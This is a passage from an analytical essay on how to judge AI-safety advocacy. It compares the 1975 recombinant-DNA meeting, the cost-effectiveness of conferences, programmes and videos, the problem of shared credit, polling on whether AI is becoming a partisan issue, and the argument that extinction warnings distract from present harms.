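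This meeting's influence on policy is unusually easy to trace. Berg's letter had asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, to set up an advisory committee, and the committee first met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 the NIH turned the scientists' recommendations into detailed guidelines for the institutions it funded. It also enforced them. In 1981 it punished Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, for using recombinant DNA in two patients abroad without the required approval, and he lost research grants.

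AI has no equivalent of the NIH. Private investors pay for the largest models, and a developer who ignores a conference's recommendations doesn't lose its funding and may attract more by releasing a product before its rivals. Biologists in 1974 competed for discoveries and prizes, but hardly anyone was selling products made with the technique, so a pause only delayed their work by a few months. The pause lasted about seven months, slightly longer than the one FLI requested in 2023.

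The biologists also knew which experiments worried them and already had precautions, because microbiologists had long handled dangerous germs. They could later relax the rules as evidence accumulated that the work was safer than they had feared. AI developers can limit a model's access to the internet, but they can't yet specify precautions that would reliably contain a system more capable than they are. AI researchers also agree less about the hazard than the biologists did. A researcher who shares Weld's view would see little reason to accept burdensome rules against a danger that seemed remote.

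Under the 1975 model, the NIH guidelines didn't legally bind private companies, though many followed them voluntarily once a biotechnology industry developed. Private companies do nearly all frontier AI development. A government could bind them by making permission to train or sell a model depend on safety rules. Aguirre reached roughly this conclusion when he wrote that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". A conference could still help write the rules, but a legislature would have to make them binding, as the NIH did in 1976 for the research it funded.

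### A call for a treaty in 2026

In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders, held a forum in New York on autonomous weapons. FLI reports that ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiating a binding treaty in November, at a review conference of the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. That call is the documented result. Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject than existential risk, but the forum is useful for tracing an event's effects because it asked a specific body for a specific action by a specific date.

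An evaluator working backwards would find the 2017 principle against an arms race and an open letter from July 2015, which Russell and Toby Walsh presented at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Conn reports that more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter. FLI has therefore worked on the subject for 11 years. But campaigners and many governments have also pressed for a treaty throughout that time, and in 2023 the UN secretary-general said states should conclude one by 2026. The ministers could easily have made the same call without FLI. As with lobbying legislators, recording each government's position beforehand would help to show whether the forum changed it.

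The same caution applies to a meeting in April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for cooperation on AI safety. The White House was considering an executive order on oversight of frontier models at around that time, but the meeting may not have prompted it. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* dates the start of the White House's deliberations to the weeks before a summit in Beijing, and describes both Sanders and the administration as reacting to how quickly AI models were improving.

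## Cost-effectiveness and the problem of shared credit

An event can have a real effect and still be a poor use of money, because the same money might have achieved more elsewhere. To compare events, a funder needs to know what each one cost, what it changed, and how much that change is worth.

cost-effectiveness = (counterfactual effect × value of one unit of the effect) / full cost

Cost is the easiest figure to find, though organisers often leave part of it out. EA Global, the Centre for Effective Altruism's series of large conferences, cost about $1,600 per attendee in 2024, according to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*. Payments from attendees reduced CEA's share to about $1,300, but didn't reduce the resources the conferences used. Neither figure includes attendees' time. If a weekend is worth $800 to the average attendee, the full cost is $2,400 per attendee. In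 the comments on *How much do EAGs cost and why*, a father of two wrote that losing a whole weekend mattered much more to him than a $200 difference in ticket price.

The counterfactual effect can also be smaller than it looks. At the 2024 London conference, an attendee from a farmed-animal charity met a donor who later gave it about $35,000. The attendee estimated a 5% chance that they would have met otherwise, so the conference seems to have brought the charity about $33,000. But if the donor would otherwise have given the money to a similar charity, animals gained little from the meeting.

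Value is the hardest part to estimate, because nobody can measure how much a new researcher or a letter to a legislator reduces the risk of extinction. Evaluators therefore count something else that they hope correlates with the reduction in risk.

### Connections per dollar

CEA estimates how many connections an event produces by multiplying the average number that people report by the number of attendees. A connection is someone an attendee would now feel comfortable asking for a favour. *The best EA Global yet and other updates* gives the figures for London in 2021. About 900 people attended in person and made an average of 10.24 connections each, or roughly 9,200 in total. Another 630 attended online and made an average of 2.41 each, which adds about 1,500.

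CEA expects this method to overestimate the number of connections, because sociable attendees are more likely to answer the survey. The bias was probably modest in London, where 74% of attendees answered and early respondents reported no more connections than those who answered only after being offered a free book.

Ollie Base of CEA compared conferences with retreats by the connections attendees made in *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (2023). He surveyed about 500 people who had attended events in late 2022, and counted staff and organiser time as well as bills in the costs.

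| | Five conferences | Seven retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $3.14 million | $203,000 |
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
| Cost per attendee | $880 | $1,573 |
| Connections per attendee | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Additional connections caused by CEA's support | 20,667 | 655 |
| Cost per additional connection | $152 | $310 |

Attendees reported about as many connections at the retreats as at the conferences, though Base had expected retreats to produce more or deeper ones. The conferences did better mainly because they cost little more than half as much per person. Including attendees' time would narrow the gap. If each person's time were worth $500, the retreats would cost 1.5 times as much per person as the conferences, instead of 1.8 times.

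The estimate of additional connections also depends on what organisers said they would have done without CEA's money. Base estimated from their answers that 16% of the conferences' value and 35% of the retreats' value would have existed anyway, partly because other funders might have paid. This adjustment is fair for CEA but misleading for the movement as a whole, because the other funders' money would have come out of some other project.

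The conference figures may also include an online event. Base lists five in-person conferences, whose attendees averaged 7.8 connections. An online conference averaged 3.7, and counting it as a sixth event gives an average of 7.1, the figure used in the comparison. If the total of 3,568 attendees also includes the online ones, the in-person conferences cost more than $880 per attendee, and their advantage over retreats is smaller.

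That online conference cost only $50 to $80 per person, or about $14 to $22 per connection before any adjustment. One of CEA's organisers commented on *How much do EAGs cost and why* that if connections per dollar were all that counted, virtual conferences "might be all that we do". But he thought people were much less likely to make a big career change after meeting online than in person. He said CEA's real aim was roughly changes of plan per dollar, weighted by their impact, but it had no measure of that. CEA has since expanded its virtual events anyway, and reports that attendance more than doubled in 2025, from 1,230 to 2,630.

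The number of connections per dollar also depends heavily on venue rent. A 2023 conference in New York produced 10.8 connections per attendee, the most at any American event. *EAGxNYC Retrospective* reports that the cost per connection was still high, almost entirely because the organisers had to find a venue in the city at fairly short notice.

A more basic criticism is that the measure doesn't account for who meets whom. If a conference doubles the number of students it admits, students will mostly meet more students, while experienced people may have to talk to more students before finding someone they want to hire. The commenter who made this point about the London conference suggested asking a random sample of attendees to follow up on their connections and seeing who replied. CEA largely agreed and said it already planned to check, but only 5% to 10% of attendees answer its follow-up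 surveys.

Base tried to account for quality by scoring what people wrote about the events. He gave 50 points for starting a project, 20 for a job, internship or full-time grant, 10 for moving to a new cause, 5 for finding a future collaborator and 1 for being inspired to take an opportunity more seriously. He reduced each score if the person thought the outcome might have happened anyway. The conferences cost $1,219 per point and the retreats $1,711, so the conferences' advantage shrank from a factor of about 2 to 1.4. At each event, the top three stories accounted for between 20% and 55% of the points. This fits the belief that a few people get most of the benefit, but as Base acknowledges, a scale that runs from 1 to 50 makes such a result likely. He was about 75% confident that the conferences were better value.

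### Scoring careers and research

Future Academy, a training programme run by Impact Academy, scores changes in people's careers directly. Its staff rate each fellow's expected contribution before and after the programme, then estimate how much of the change the programme caused. In their own example, a fellow called Alice starts at 2, because she may have a successful career but probably not in a field they consider a priority. She finishes at 10, because she is applying for a full-time junior job in such a field. Alice and the staff think the programme caused 10% of the change:

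(10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8

This is much more careful than crediting the programme with all eight points, but the result depends on the 10%, which Alice and the people who trained her guessed. At 5% the score would be 0.4, and at 30% it would be 2.4. If the programme spent $4,000 on her, each point cost $5,000 at 10% and about $1,700 at 30%.

A causal share of 10% also means that Alice would have reached 9.2 without the programme. Putting the guess this way makes it easier to check against the careers of rejected applicants. Alice's ten points are for applying for a job, so somebody should lower her score if she doesn't get it.

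The Center for AI Safety has tried to measure the value of programmes in years of research. Its unit is one year of work by a research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as making AI systems robust against deliberate attacks. More relevant topics and more capable researchers count for more, and work done a year later counts for 20% less.

| Programme | Cost | Research-years gained | Per $1 million |
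|---|---|---|---|
| Social at a major AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Paying one excellent scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |

The last row shows how the unit works. The Center assumed that the scientist would be ten times as able as average and would move from an irrelevant topic to one ten times as relevant as the standard. One year of work therefore counts as 100, which falls to 84 mainly because of the yearly discount.

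The social owes its extraordinary result to a tiny change in a large number of people. A professor counts as ten scientists in the model. If an evening's conversation makes a professor's later research more relevant by 0.05 of a unit, the gain is

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

research-years for every year the professor goes on working, before discounting. At about $15 per guest, even such a small shift looks like a bargain. But no survey of a few hundred guests could distinguish a shift of that size from none at all.

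When a reader asked where the estimates of these shifts came from, the Center said it had asked people who worked on the programmes what they believed participants would research with and without the programmes, then combined their answers with its own judgement of each topic's relevance. It hoped to survey participants in future. For the student programmes, it calculated that switching between two plausible views of the topics' relevance could change the result a thousandfold. The models are useful as a starting point for discussion, as the Center intended, because critics can see which assumptions to dispute, but they are too uncertain to justify replacing a student group with a party.

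### What a minute of video is worth

In September 2025, Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch ranked makers of AI safety videos by quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. The calculation multiplies six numbers and divides by the cost:

views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message / cost

The first three give the minutes people spent watching, and the other three are ratings. Audience is how important it is to reach these viewers, where 1 is a random person anywhere in the world. Fidelity is how well a video conveys an important idea, where 1 is the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about a decade. Message runs from 1, for exactly what the evaluator wants viewers to hear, to −1, for the opposite. Chen and Abramovitch counted creators' unpaid time as a cost, so that no creator would look efficient just by working for free.

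They found that good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average world income of about $6 an hour to watch would buy ten unadjusted minutes per dollar.

Two invented projects show how much the ratings matter:

| | Short clips | Long interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Length | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| Share watched | 50% | 25% |
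| Minutes watched | 500,000 | 300,000 |
| Cost | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Audience × fidelity × message | 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 | 6 × 0.5 × 1 = 3 |
| Adjusted minutes per dollar | 40 | 90 |

The interviews win easily. But if another evaluator thinks their audience is no more important than the clips' audience and changes the 6 to a 2, the interviews fall to 30 and the clips win, even though the views, costs and videos are the same.

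Actual disagreements have been larger than this. Chen and Abramovitch gave one YouTube channel a combined rating of 0.2. Its owner used the same three ratings and got 2.7, more than 13 times as high. Chen and Abramovitch had also underestimated the viewing time of the owner's TikTok clips by a factor of about ten.

The audience ratings also had a weak basis. Abramovitch had asked roughly 50 people, mostly at a San Francisco co-working space and a regular social event, which AI safety video makers they watched. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of him. This is some evidence of his influence, but Miles had been making such videos for longer than almost anybody else, and people elsewhere might have named someone different.

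Abramovitch replied that anyone could put their own ratings into the public spreadsheet, and that creators generally wanted a method that gave them better numbers. Both points are fair, and the second is a reason to have someone with no stake in the ranking choose the ratings, preferably before seeing how many minutes each channel had.

The channel's owner objected more broadly in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that watching a video is different from acting on it. In May 2025 a small channel called Siliconversations released a video almost entirely about how to email a legislator with ControlAI's online tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A polished video that ControlAI made with the channel Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, the owner believes, produced many fewer emails, which would mean more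 than 700 views per email. The second video could easily rank higher by minutes watched.

The owner suggested replacing minutes with views multiplied by the share of viewers who act, but admitted that this could be short-sighted, since a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. The proposal also adds ratings for originality and for how neglected the type of video is. With five ratings that could each be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 32 in either direction.

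Other critics doubted that the hundredth minute of viewing is worth as much as the first. Abramovitch thought the value fell too slowly to make much difference, and asked when anyone had last acted because of a video lasting under a minute. An experiment that randomly showed people a short or a long version and counted the emails each group sent could settle this better than intuition.

80,000 Hours' first long video, about the scenario *AI 2027*, cost around $160,000 including staff time. People watched it for 1.4 million hours, so each hour of viewing cost about 11 cents. 80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of video is worth between 1/3 and 1/300 of an hour spent reading its website, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. It considers even the higher figure good value compared with its other programmes, but says it doesn't yet know whether the videos change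 what people do.

### Three programmes and one recruit

Videos, talks, courses and conferences often reach the same people. Suppose someone hears a talk, takes a course and meets an employer at a conference, and would not have entered the field if any of the three had been missing. Each organiser can truthfully claim one recruit, so together they claim three, although only one person changed careers.

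*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* describes the general case. If four organisations are all necessary for a benefit, each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole benefit, and so do the four together. These claims are consistent because each organisation's figure measures what would have been lost if that organisation alone had been missing. The figures shouldn't be added up, because the total can be too high, as it is here, or too low. If somebody is recruited after hearing the same argument at two talks, either of which would have been enough, neither talk has a counterfactual effect on its own, although the person would not have been recruited if neither had taken place.

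Shared credit can lead funders to overspend. Suppose the talk costs $1,000 per recruit, the course $4,000 and the conference $5,000, and each has a separate funder willing to pay up to $8,000 for a recruit. Each funder agrees to pay because the cost is below their limit, but together they spend $10,000 on the same person, more than any of them thought a recruit was worth.

Evaluators can stop the claims from exceeding the total by dividing the credit. One method from game theory, the Shapley value, gives each programme the average of what it adds when it joins, taken across every possible starting order. The three programmes here can start in six orders, and the recruit appears only when the last one joins. Each programme comes last in two of the six, so each gets a third of the credit.

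However, crediting each programme with a third of a recruit is a poor guide to what to fund. It triples the apparent cost per recruit to $3,000, $12,000 and $15,000, so the funders would keep the talk and drop the other two programmes, even though the talk would recruit nobody without them.

Marginal effects and shares of credit have different uses. If the talk and the conference will certainly go ahead, a funder deciding whether to pay for the course needs its marginal effect, which is one recruit for $4,000. Turning the course down because it deserves only a third of the credit would lose the recruit. If the talk and the conference also need funding, the funders should decide whether one recruit is worth the $10,000 that all three cost together. Shares of credit are useful afterwards, for dividing a prize or for writing annual reports whose totals can be added up without counting the same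 recruit more than once.

Real careers are rarely as simple, but the overlap is common. Both the Harvard student group and MATS, for example, could count Adam, from Bergal's collection, as a success. Global health has had a similar problem. A World Health Organization staff member once added up the deaths attributed to four major diseases in one poorer country and got more than the total number of deaths there. This led to a separate project that counted each death only once.

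Recruitment programmes could do the same by giving an outside evaluator the names of the recruits they claim. If three programmes together spend $6 million and report 100, 80 and 60 recruits, the cost appears to be $25,000 per recruit. If the lists contain only 150 different people, the cost is $40,000 each. If a comparison group also suggests that a third of those people would have entered the field anyway, the programmes spent $60,000 for each person they added.

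## Whether campaigns polarise opinion

A campaign that recruits people cheaply could still do more harm than good if it turned half the country against the measures it promotes. People call this danger polarisation, but they use the word to mean disagreement, sorting by party or hostility. Voters disagree if half of them want a pause in AI development and half don't. If each party's supporters also split evenly, politicians in both parties have voters on both sides and some reason to compromise. If instead every Democrat wants the pause and every Republican opposes it, national support is still 50%, but voters have sorted themselves by party. Hostility means that people in one camp dislike and distrust the other, and may reject a proposal because of who supports it. The polls on AI measure disagreement and sorting, but provide little evidence about hostility.

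The argument against campaigning is that campaigns make AI more salient, parties take up salient issues, the parties take opposite sides, and policy then stalls. Campaigns cause this harm only if all four claims are true.

### Has AI become a party issue?

AI is becoming more salient, though from a very low starting level, and news probably contributed more to the rise than campaign events did. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing share of Americans wanted the president and Congress to prioritise AI, although inflation and the economy still came first. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 74% of likely voters polled in June expected AI to become a more important political issue. AI would probably have become more political even without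 the campaigns.

Political parties were slow to take up AI as an issue. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) found that AI and automation did not feature prominently in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe or the United States. That had begun to change by the autumn of 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes data centres as prominent in major midterm races and President Trump as opposed to a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. But the dispute over data centres is largely about electricity bills and local land, so candidates could have taken it up without a campaign about extinction.

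Politicians haven't divided neatly by party. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws. Bernie Sanders, on the left, and Steve Bannon, a Trump ally on the far right, have both called for federal action, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), a Chinese-language report on a Reuters/Ipsos poll.

Voters are also divided over which party to trust with AI. In mid-September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. A poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC then put the parties almost level, with 23% trusting the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).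 These differing results suggest that neither party has an established advantage on the issue.

### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The gap between Republicans and Democrats on AI depends on the question. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center found hardly any difference in general concern about AI (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). That October, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*) found much the same for perceived risk. The gaps were wider in Pew's later survey on trust (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). They were widest on questions about the president in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

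| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is highly risky for society | Eom and colleagues | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
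| Not confident that US companies will develop AI responsibly | Gottfried and colleagues | 65% | 53% | 12 |
| Want more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Want stricter government regulation | 商傳媒 | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The smallest gaps could be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute's sample included about 340 Republicans. If it included about as many Democrats, sampling error could easily produce a five-point gap even if the two parties did not differ.

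The near-equality in Pew's 2025 survey may have been brief. Two years earlier, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats had been more concerned than excited. By 2025 the Republican figure had fallen by nine points and the Democratic figure had risen by five. At that pace, the Democratic figure would have been about eight points higher than the Republican one a year later. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, asking a slightly different question, found 61% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans more concerned than excited, a gap of nine points. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that the parties' views crossed and then moved apart.

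YouGov found that concern about extinction from AI has grown since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. This also suggests some sorting by ideology, though it doesn't show that campaigners caused it.

Trust in government is a better clue to the cause. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under Trump, the figures were 61% and 74%, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Campaigners gave much the same warnings throughout, so the change of president explains the reversal far better than their campaigns do.

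Republicans' and Democrats' views of AI companies also diverged. Gottfried and colleagues found no meaningful party difference in 2024 in whether people trusted companies to develop AI responsibly. In the Axios Harris poll, which ranks the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America, OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reports. The newspaper's claim that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies seems exaggerated, since 35% of Democrats in the same poll said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

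Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a gap of only one point. Campaigners warn about both companies, so their warnings alone can't easily explain why opinion split much more over one company than the other. The companies' relations with the Trump administration might explain the difference. Earlier that year, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after it refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. This may have made Democrats warm to the company, but two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

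Partisans may also be separating over AI's threat to their jobs. Using a Gallup panel of workers, Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found no clear party difference through 2025 in how likely people thought they were to lose work to AI. By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 points had opened. Democrats also used AI more at work, but that difference disappeared after adjusting for education. The gap in expected job loss remained after the adjustment, so it is more likely to reflect a difference in beliefs.

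Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada and found four sets of beliefs about how AI will affect the economy. Dolan reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (2026) that these beliefs tended to follow party lines. People who saw AI as a threat wanted laws to prevent or delay job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. The researchers think politicians, who already know how to argue about these policies, could easily exploit the division.

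### How polls show agreement and a gap at once

In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Majorities of both parties agreed, which matters most to somebody trying to pass a bill now. The 22-point gap between the parties matters more to somebody worried about the next five years, especially if it is growing.

People also agree more readily on a goal than on what to give up for it. Ortutay and Sanders report that most people in both parties in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries (Goddard, *China Fears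 Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026). Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead. Broad support for an off switch is therefore weak evidence of support for a pause, because a pause has an obvious downside and an off switch, as presented in a survey question, has none.

Poll answers also depend on the alternatives offered. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between banning a local data centre and allowing one with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. Only 38% did when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. Its questions about controlling AI asked people to agree or disagree, and between 82% and 86% agreed. This format probably inflates the figures, because some people agree with almost anything that sounds sensible.

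Some pollsters are also advocates. The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but it has argued for AI regulation since it began in 2023. Navigator Research is a progressive project that also publishes advice on political messages. Pew takes no policy positions, and AP-NORC and Reuters/Ipsos are partnerships between news agencies and research organisations. A pollster's sympathies don't necessarily bias its results. Navigator and Reuters/Ipsos both found that 61% of Republicans wanted more or stricter regulation, which suggests that Navigator's politics didn't produce its figure. *Trump and AI* doesn't name its pollster, but no plausible bias would produce a 68-point gap if there were no real difference.

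Party differences over AI regulation may also partly reflect different views of government in general. Eom and colleagues found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support federal funding for AI research (54% to 45%) as well as regulation of AI, even though the two parties saw similar risks.

### An experiment with an invented politician

Battiston and colleagues ran an experiment to test whether political messages polarise opinion, which polls can't show because so much else changes between surveys. In October and early November 2024, they randomly assigned 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or none. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions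 and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both to promote the technology and to protect workers. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether they would sign one of three petitions on the website Change.org. The petitions matched the statements. Among people who had read no statement, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The statements changed those shares as follows:

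| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | no significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces people's willingness to mobilise. Their results support this for the optimistic and balanced statements. But the pessimistic statement, which is closest to what campaigners say, raised demand for intervention without clearly affecting the petitions. The experiment therefore gives someone planning a campaign about job losses little reason to expect it to backfire or to increase signatures.

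The statements mostly narrowed differences of opinion. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who were pessimistic to start with, and the pessimistic statement increased mentions of job losses mainly among people who were optimistic. Among people willing to sign a petition, those who read the optimistic or balanced statement were more likely to choose the balanced petition. Neither political ideology nor country made a significant difference to these effects. But differences widened among people over 65, people outside work and education, people who disliked technology, and people whose jobs were most exposed to AI. The result for the last group is worrying if AI goes on to affect many more jobs.

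Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3% did so on Change.org. Part of this gap may be due to the design, because the polling company allowed the petition link only at the end of the survey. Battiston and colleagues also couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment can show how the statements affected intentions, but not whether a pessimistic message produces more real signatures than an optimistic one.

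These results may not apply to warnings of extinction. Automation creates winners and losers, and readers can still see benefits in it after hearing about the losses. Human extinction has no winners, so it gives the parties no obvious groups to represent, which could make it less divisive than jobs. But a halt to AI development could be more divisive than retraining, because it would cost far more and would worry people who fear China. Readers also have to rely on experts, because they can't judge the danger from their own working lives. Eom and colleagues found party differences in whether people trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. In the dial tests described earlier, conservatives responded better to an account of an actual incident than to warnings from AI executives. A campaign that relies on authority may therefore divide people even if the danger itself doesn't.

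The experiment also used a single statement from an invented politician with no party, so readers couldn't tell whether their own side was speaking. It therefore left out party conflict, the part of politics most likely to divide opinion along party lines. Over years of real conflict, people hear their party's leaders repeat a position, hear the other party attack it, and learn which view their friends expect them to hold. They might read a pessimistic statement from a stranger with an open mind but reject the same words from an opponent.

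When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no remaining differences in policy preferences between the groups. This should reassure anyone who fears that one speech will divide a country, but it also means that the narrowing disappeared. A better test would name the politician's party at random and repeat the messages over several months.

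### Coalitions of left and right

Many campaigners try to keep opinion from dividing along party lines by recruiting allies from both sides before either party claims the issue. People who see a group they trust among the campaign's supporters may then feel free to agree with it.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. More than 40 organisations have endorsed it. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Progressive Democrats of America, but also the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, which supports marriage and family life. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Seismic Foundation also endorsed it. Organisations that disagree about abortion or taxes were evidently willing to endorse the same statement about AI.

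Among the groups with an obvious political leaning, more seem to lean left than right, and a Republican who notices the unions and progressive campaigners first could still see the declaration as a project of the left. Most voters will never see the list, so it may matter more to politicians. A conservative legislator who wants to support a bill can point to the Christian leaders, and a progressive one can point to the teachers.

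In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that brought together a different set of opponents. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and included Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The organisers counted over 1,000 signatures within a week.

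This statement drew support from both people who fear AI and people who welcome it, a different divide from the one between political parties. Agreement was also easier because the statement was about a company's conduct. An accelerationist could sign because Anthropic seemed hypocritical, and a safety researcher because it seemed dangerous. They would probably disagree as soon as somebody proposed a law. A coalition behind a declaration has to agree on at least some of what should happen next, so it is harder to build but more useful to a legislator.

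I know of no evidence that either text prevented sorting. Organisers could test the idea cheaply by asking Republicans about the same proposal with different lists of supporters. Half would read that unions and progressive groups support it, and the other half would see the same list with Christian and family organisations added. If the longer list raised support from 61% to 66%, the test would need about 1,450 Republicans in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

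### Does party conflict stop policy?

Policy can stall even when voters are not sharply divided by party. 商傳媒 reports that Congress had passed no law to regulate AI by October 2026, although majorities in both parties wanted stricter regulation. A likely reason is that voters give the issue little weight, and a campaign that stayed quiet to avoid polarising opinion would not change that.

Party conflict doesn't always prevent laws. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, a major expansion of health insurance, in 2010 without a single Republican vote. But a party can do this only when it controls Congress and the White House, and its opponents will try to repeal the law. How much it matters whether opinion splits by party therefore depends on what campaigners want. A state law on incident reports may need only one party, but a treaty, which is what PauseAI wants, needs the support of two-thirds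 of the senators voting, and neither party is likely to have that many seats.

Some political scientists see conflict as a condition for major change. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* that a few agencies, committees and interest groups usually control an issue and change policy in small steps. Large changes tend to come when outsiders draw the issue into wider political conflict. On this view, campaigners who want to halt an industry need a public dispute that forces politicians to choose, because they can't expect to succeed through quiet talks, where the industry has the most experience and money.

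But campaigners can't control where such a dispute leads. American gun policy was mainly about preventing crime until activists took over the National Rifle Association at its 1977 convention and turned the debate into a fight about rights. Gun laws then changed greatly, but in opposite directions. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others let courts take guns from people they consider dangerous. A state's gun laws can at least protect some of its own residents. If AI could cause human extinction, strict rules in half the states would offer little protection from a system developed in the other half.

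Campaigners may still be able to influence whether the conflict over AI sets the public against AI companies or Democrats against Republicans. The first is safer for campaigners, because most people in both parties doubt that the companies will act responsibly. But a party gap in those doubts has opened, though only since 2024. If one party comes to defend the companies and the other to attack them, a campaign against the companies will become a party conflict too.

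## Whether campaigns distort the debate

Even a campaign that doesn't divide the parties can do harm if it gives people a false picture of AI. Critics say that talk of extinction crowds out discussion of present harms, that it works as advertising for AI companies, that speakers overstate what anyone knows, and that a few rich donors manufactured the public's concern.

### Crowding out

In 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, argued in *Scientific American* for focusing on the harm AI already does instead of on the end of humanity. That June, the editors of *Nature* wrote that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk were not constructive, a claim *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), critics reason that talent, money and attention are limited, so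 whatever goes to an unlikely catastrophe can't help the people AI is harming now, many of them in marginalised communities.

Limited public attention doesn't by itself prove that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it reduced work on present harms. ChatGPT, for example, could have increased both investment in AI and fear of it, so the fear need not have caused the investment. The attention given to extinction could also have come from subjects unrelated to AI, and someone who starts worrying about rogue AI might become more alert to biased AI too.

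Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk makes people less concerned about the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

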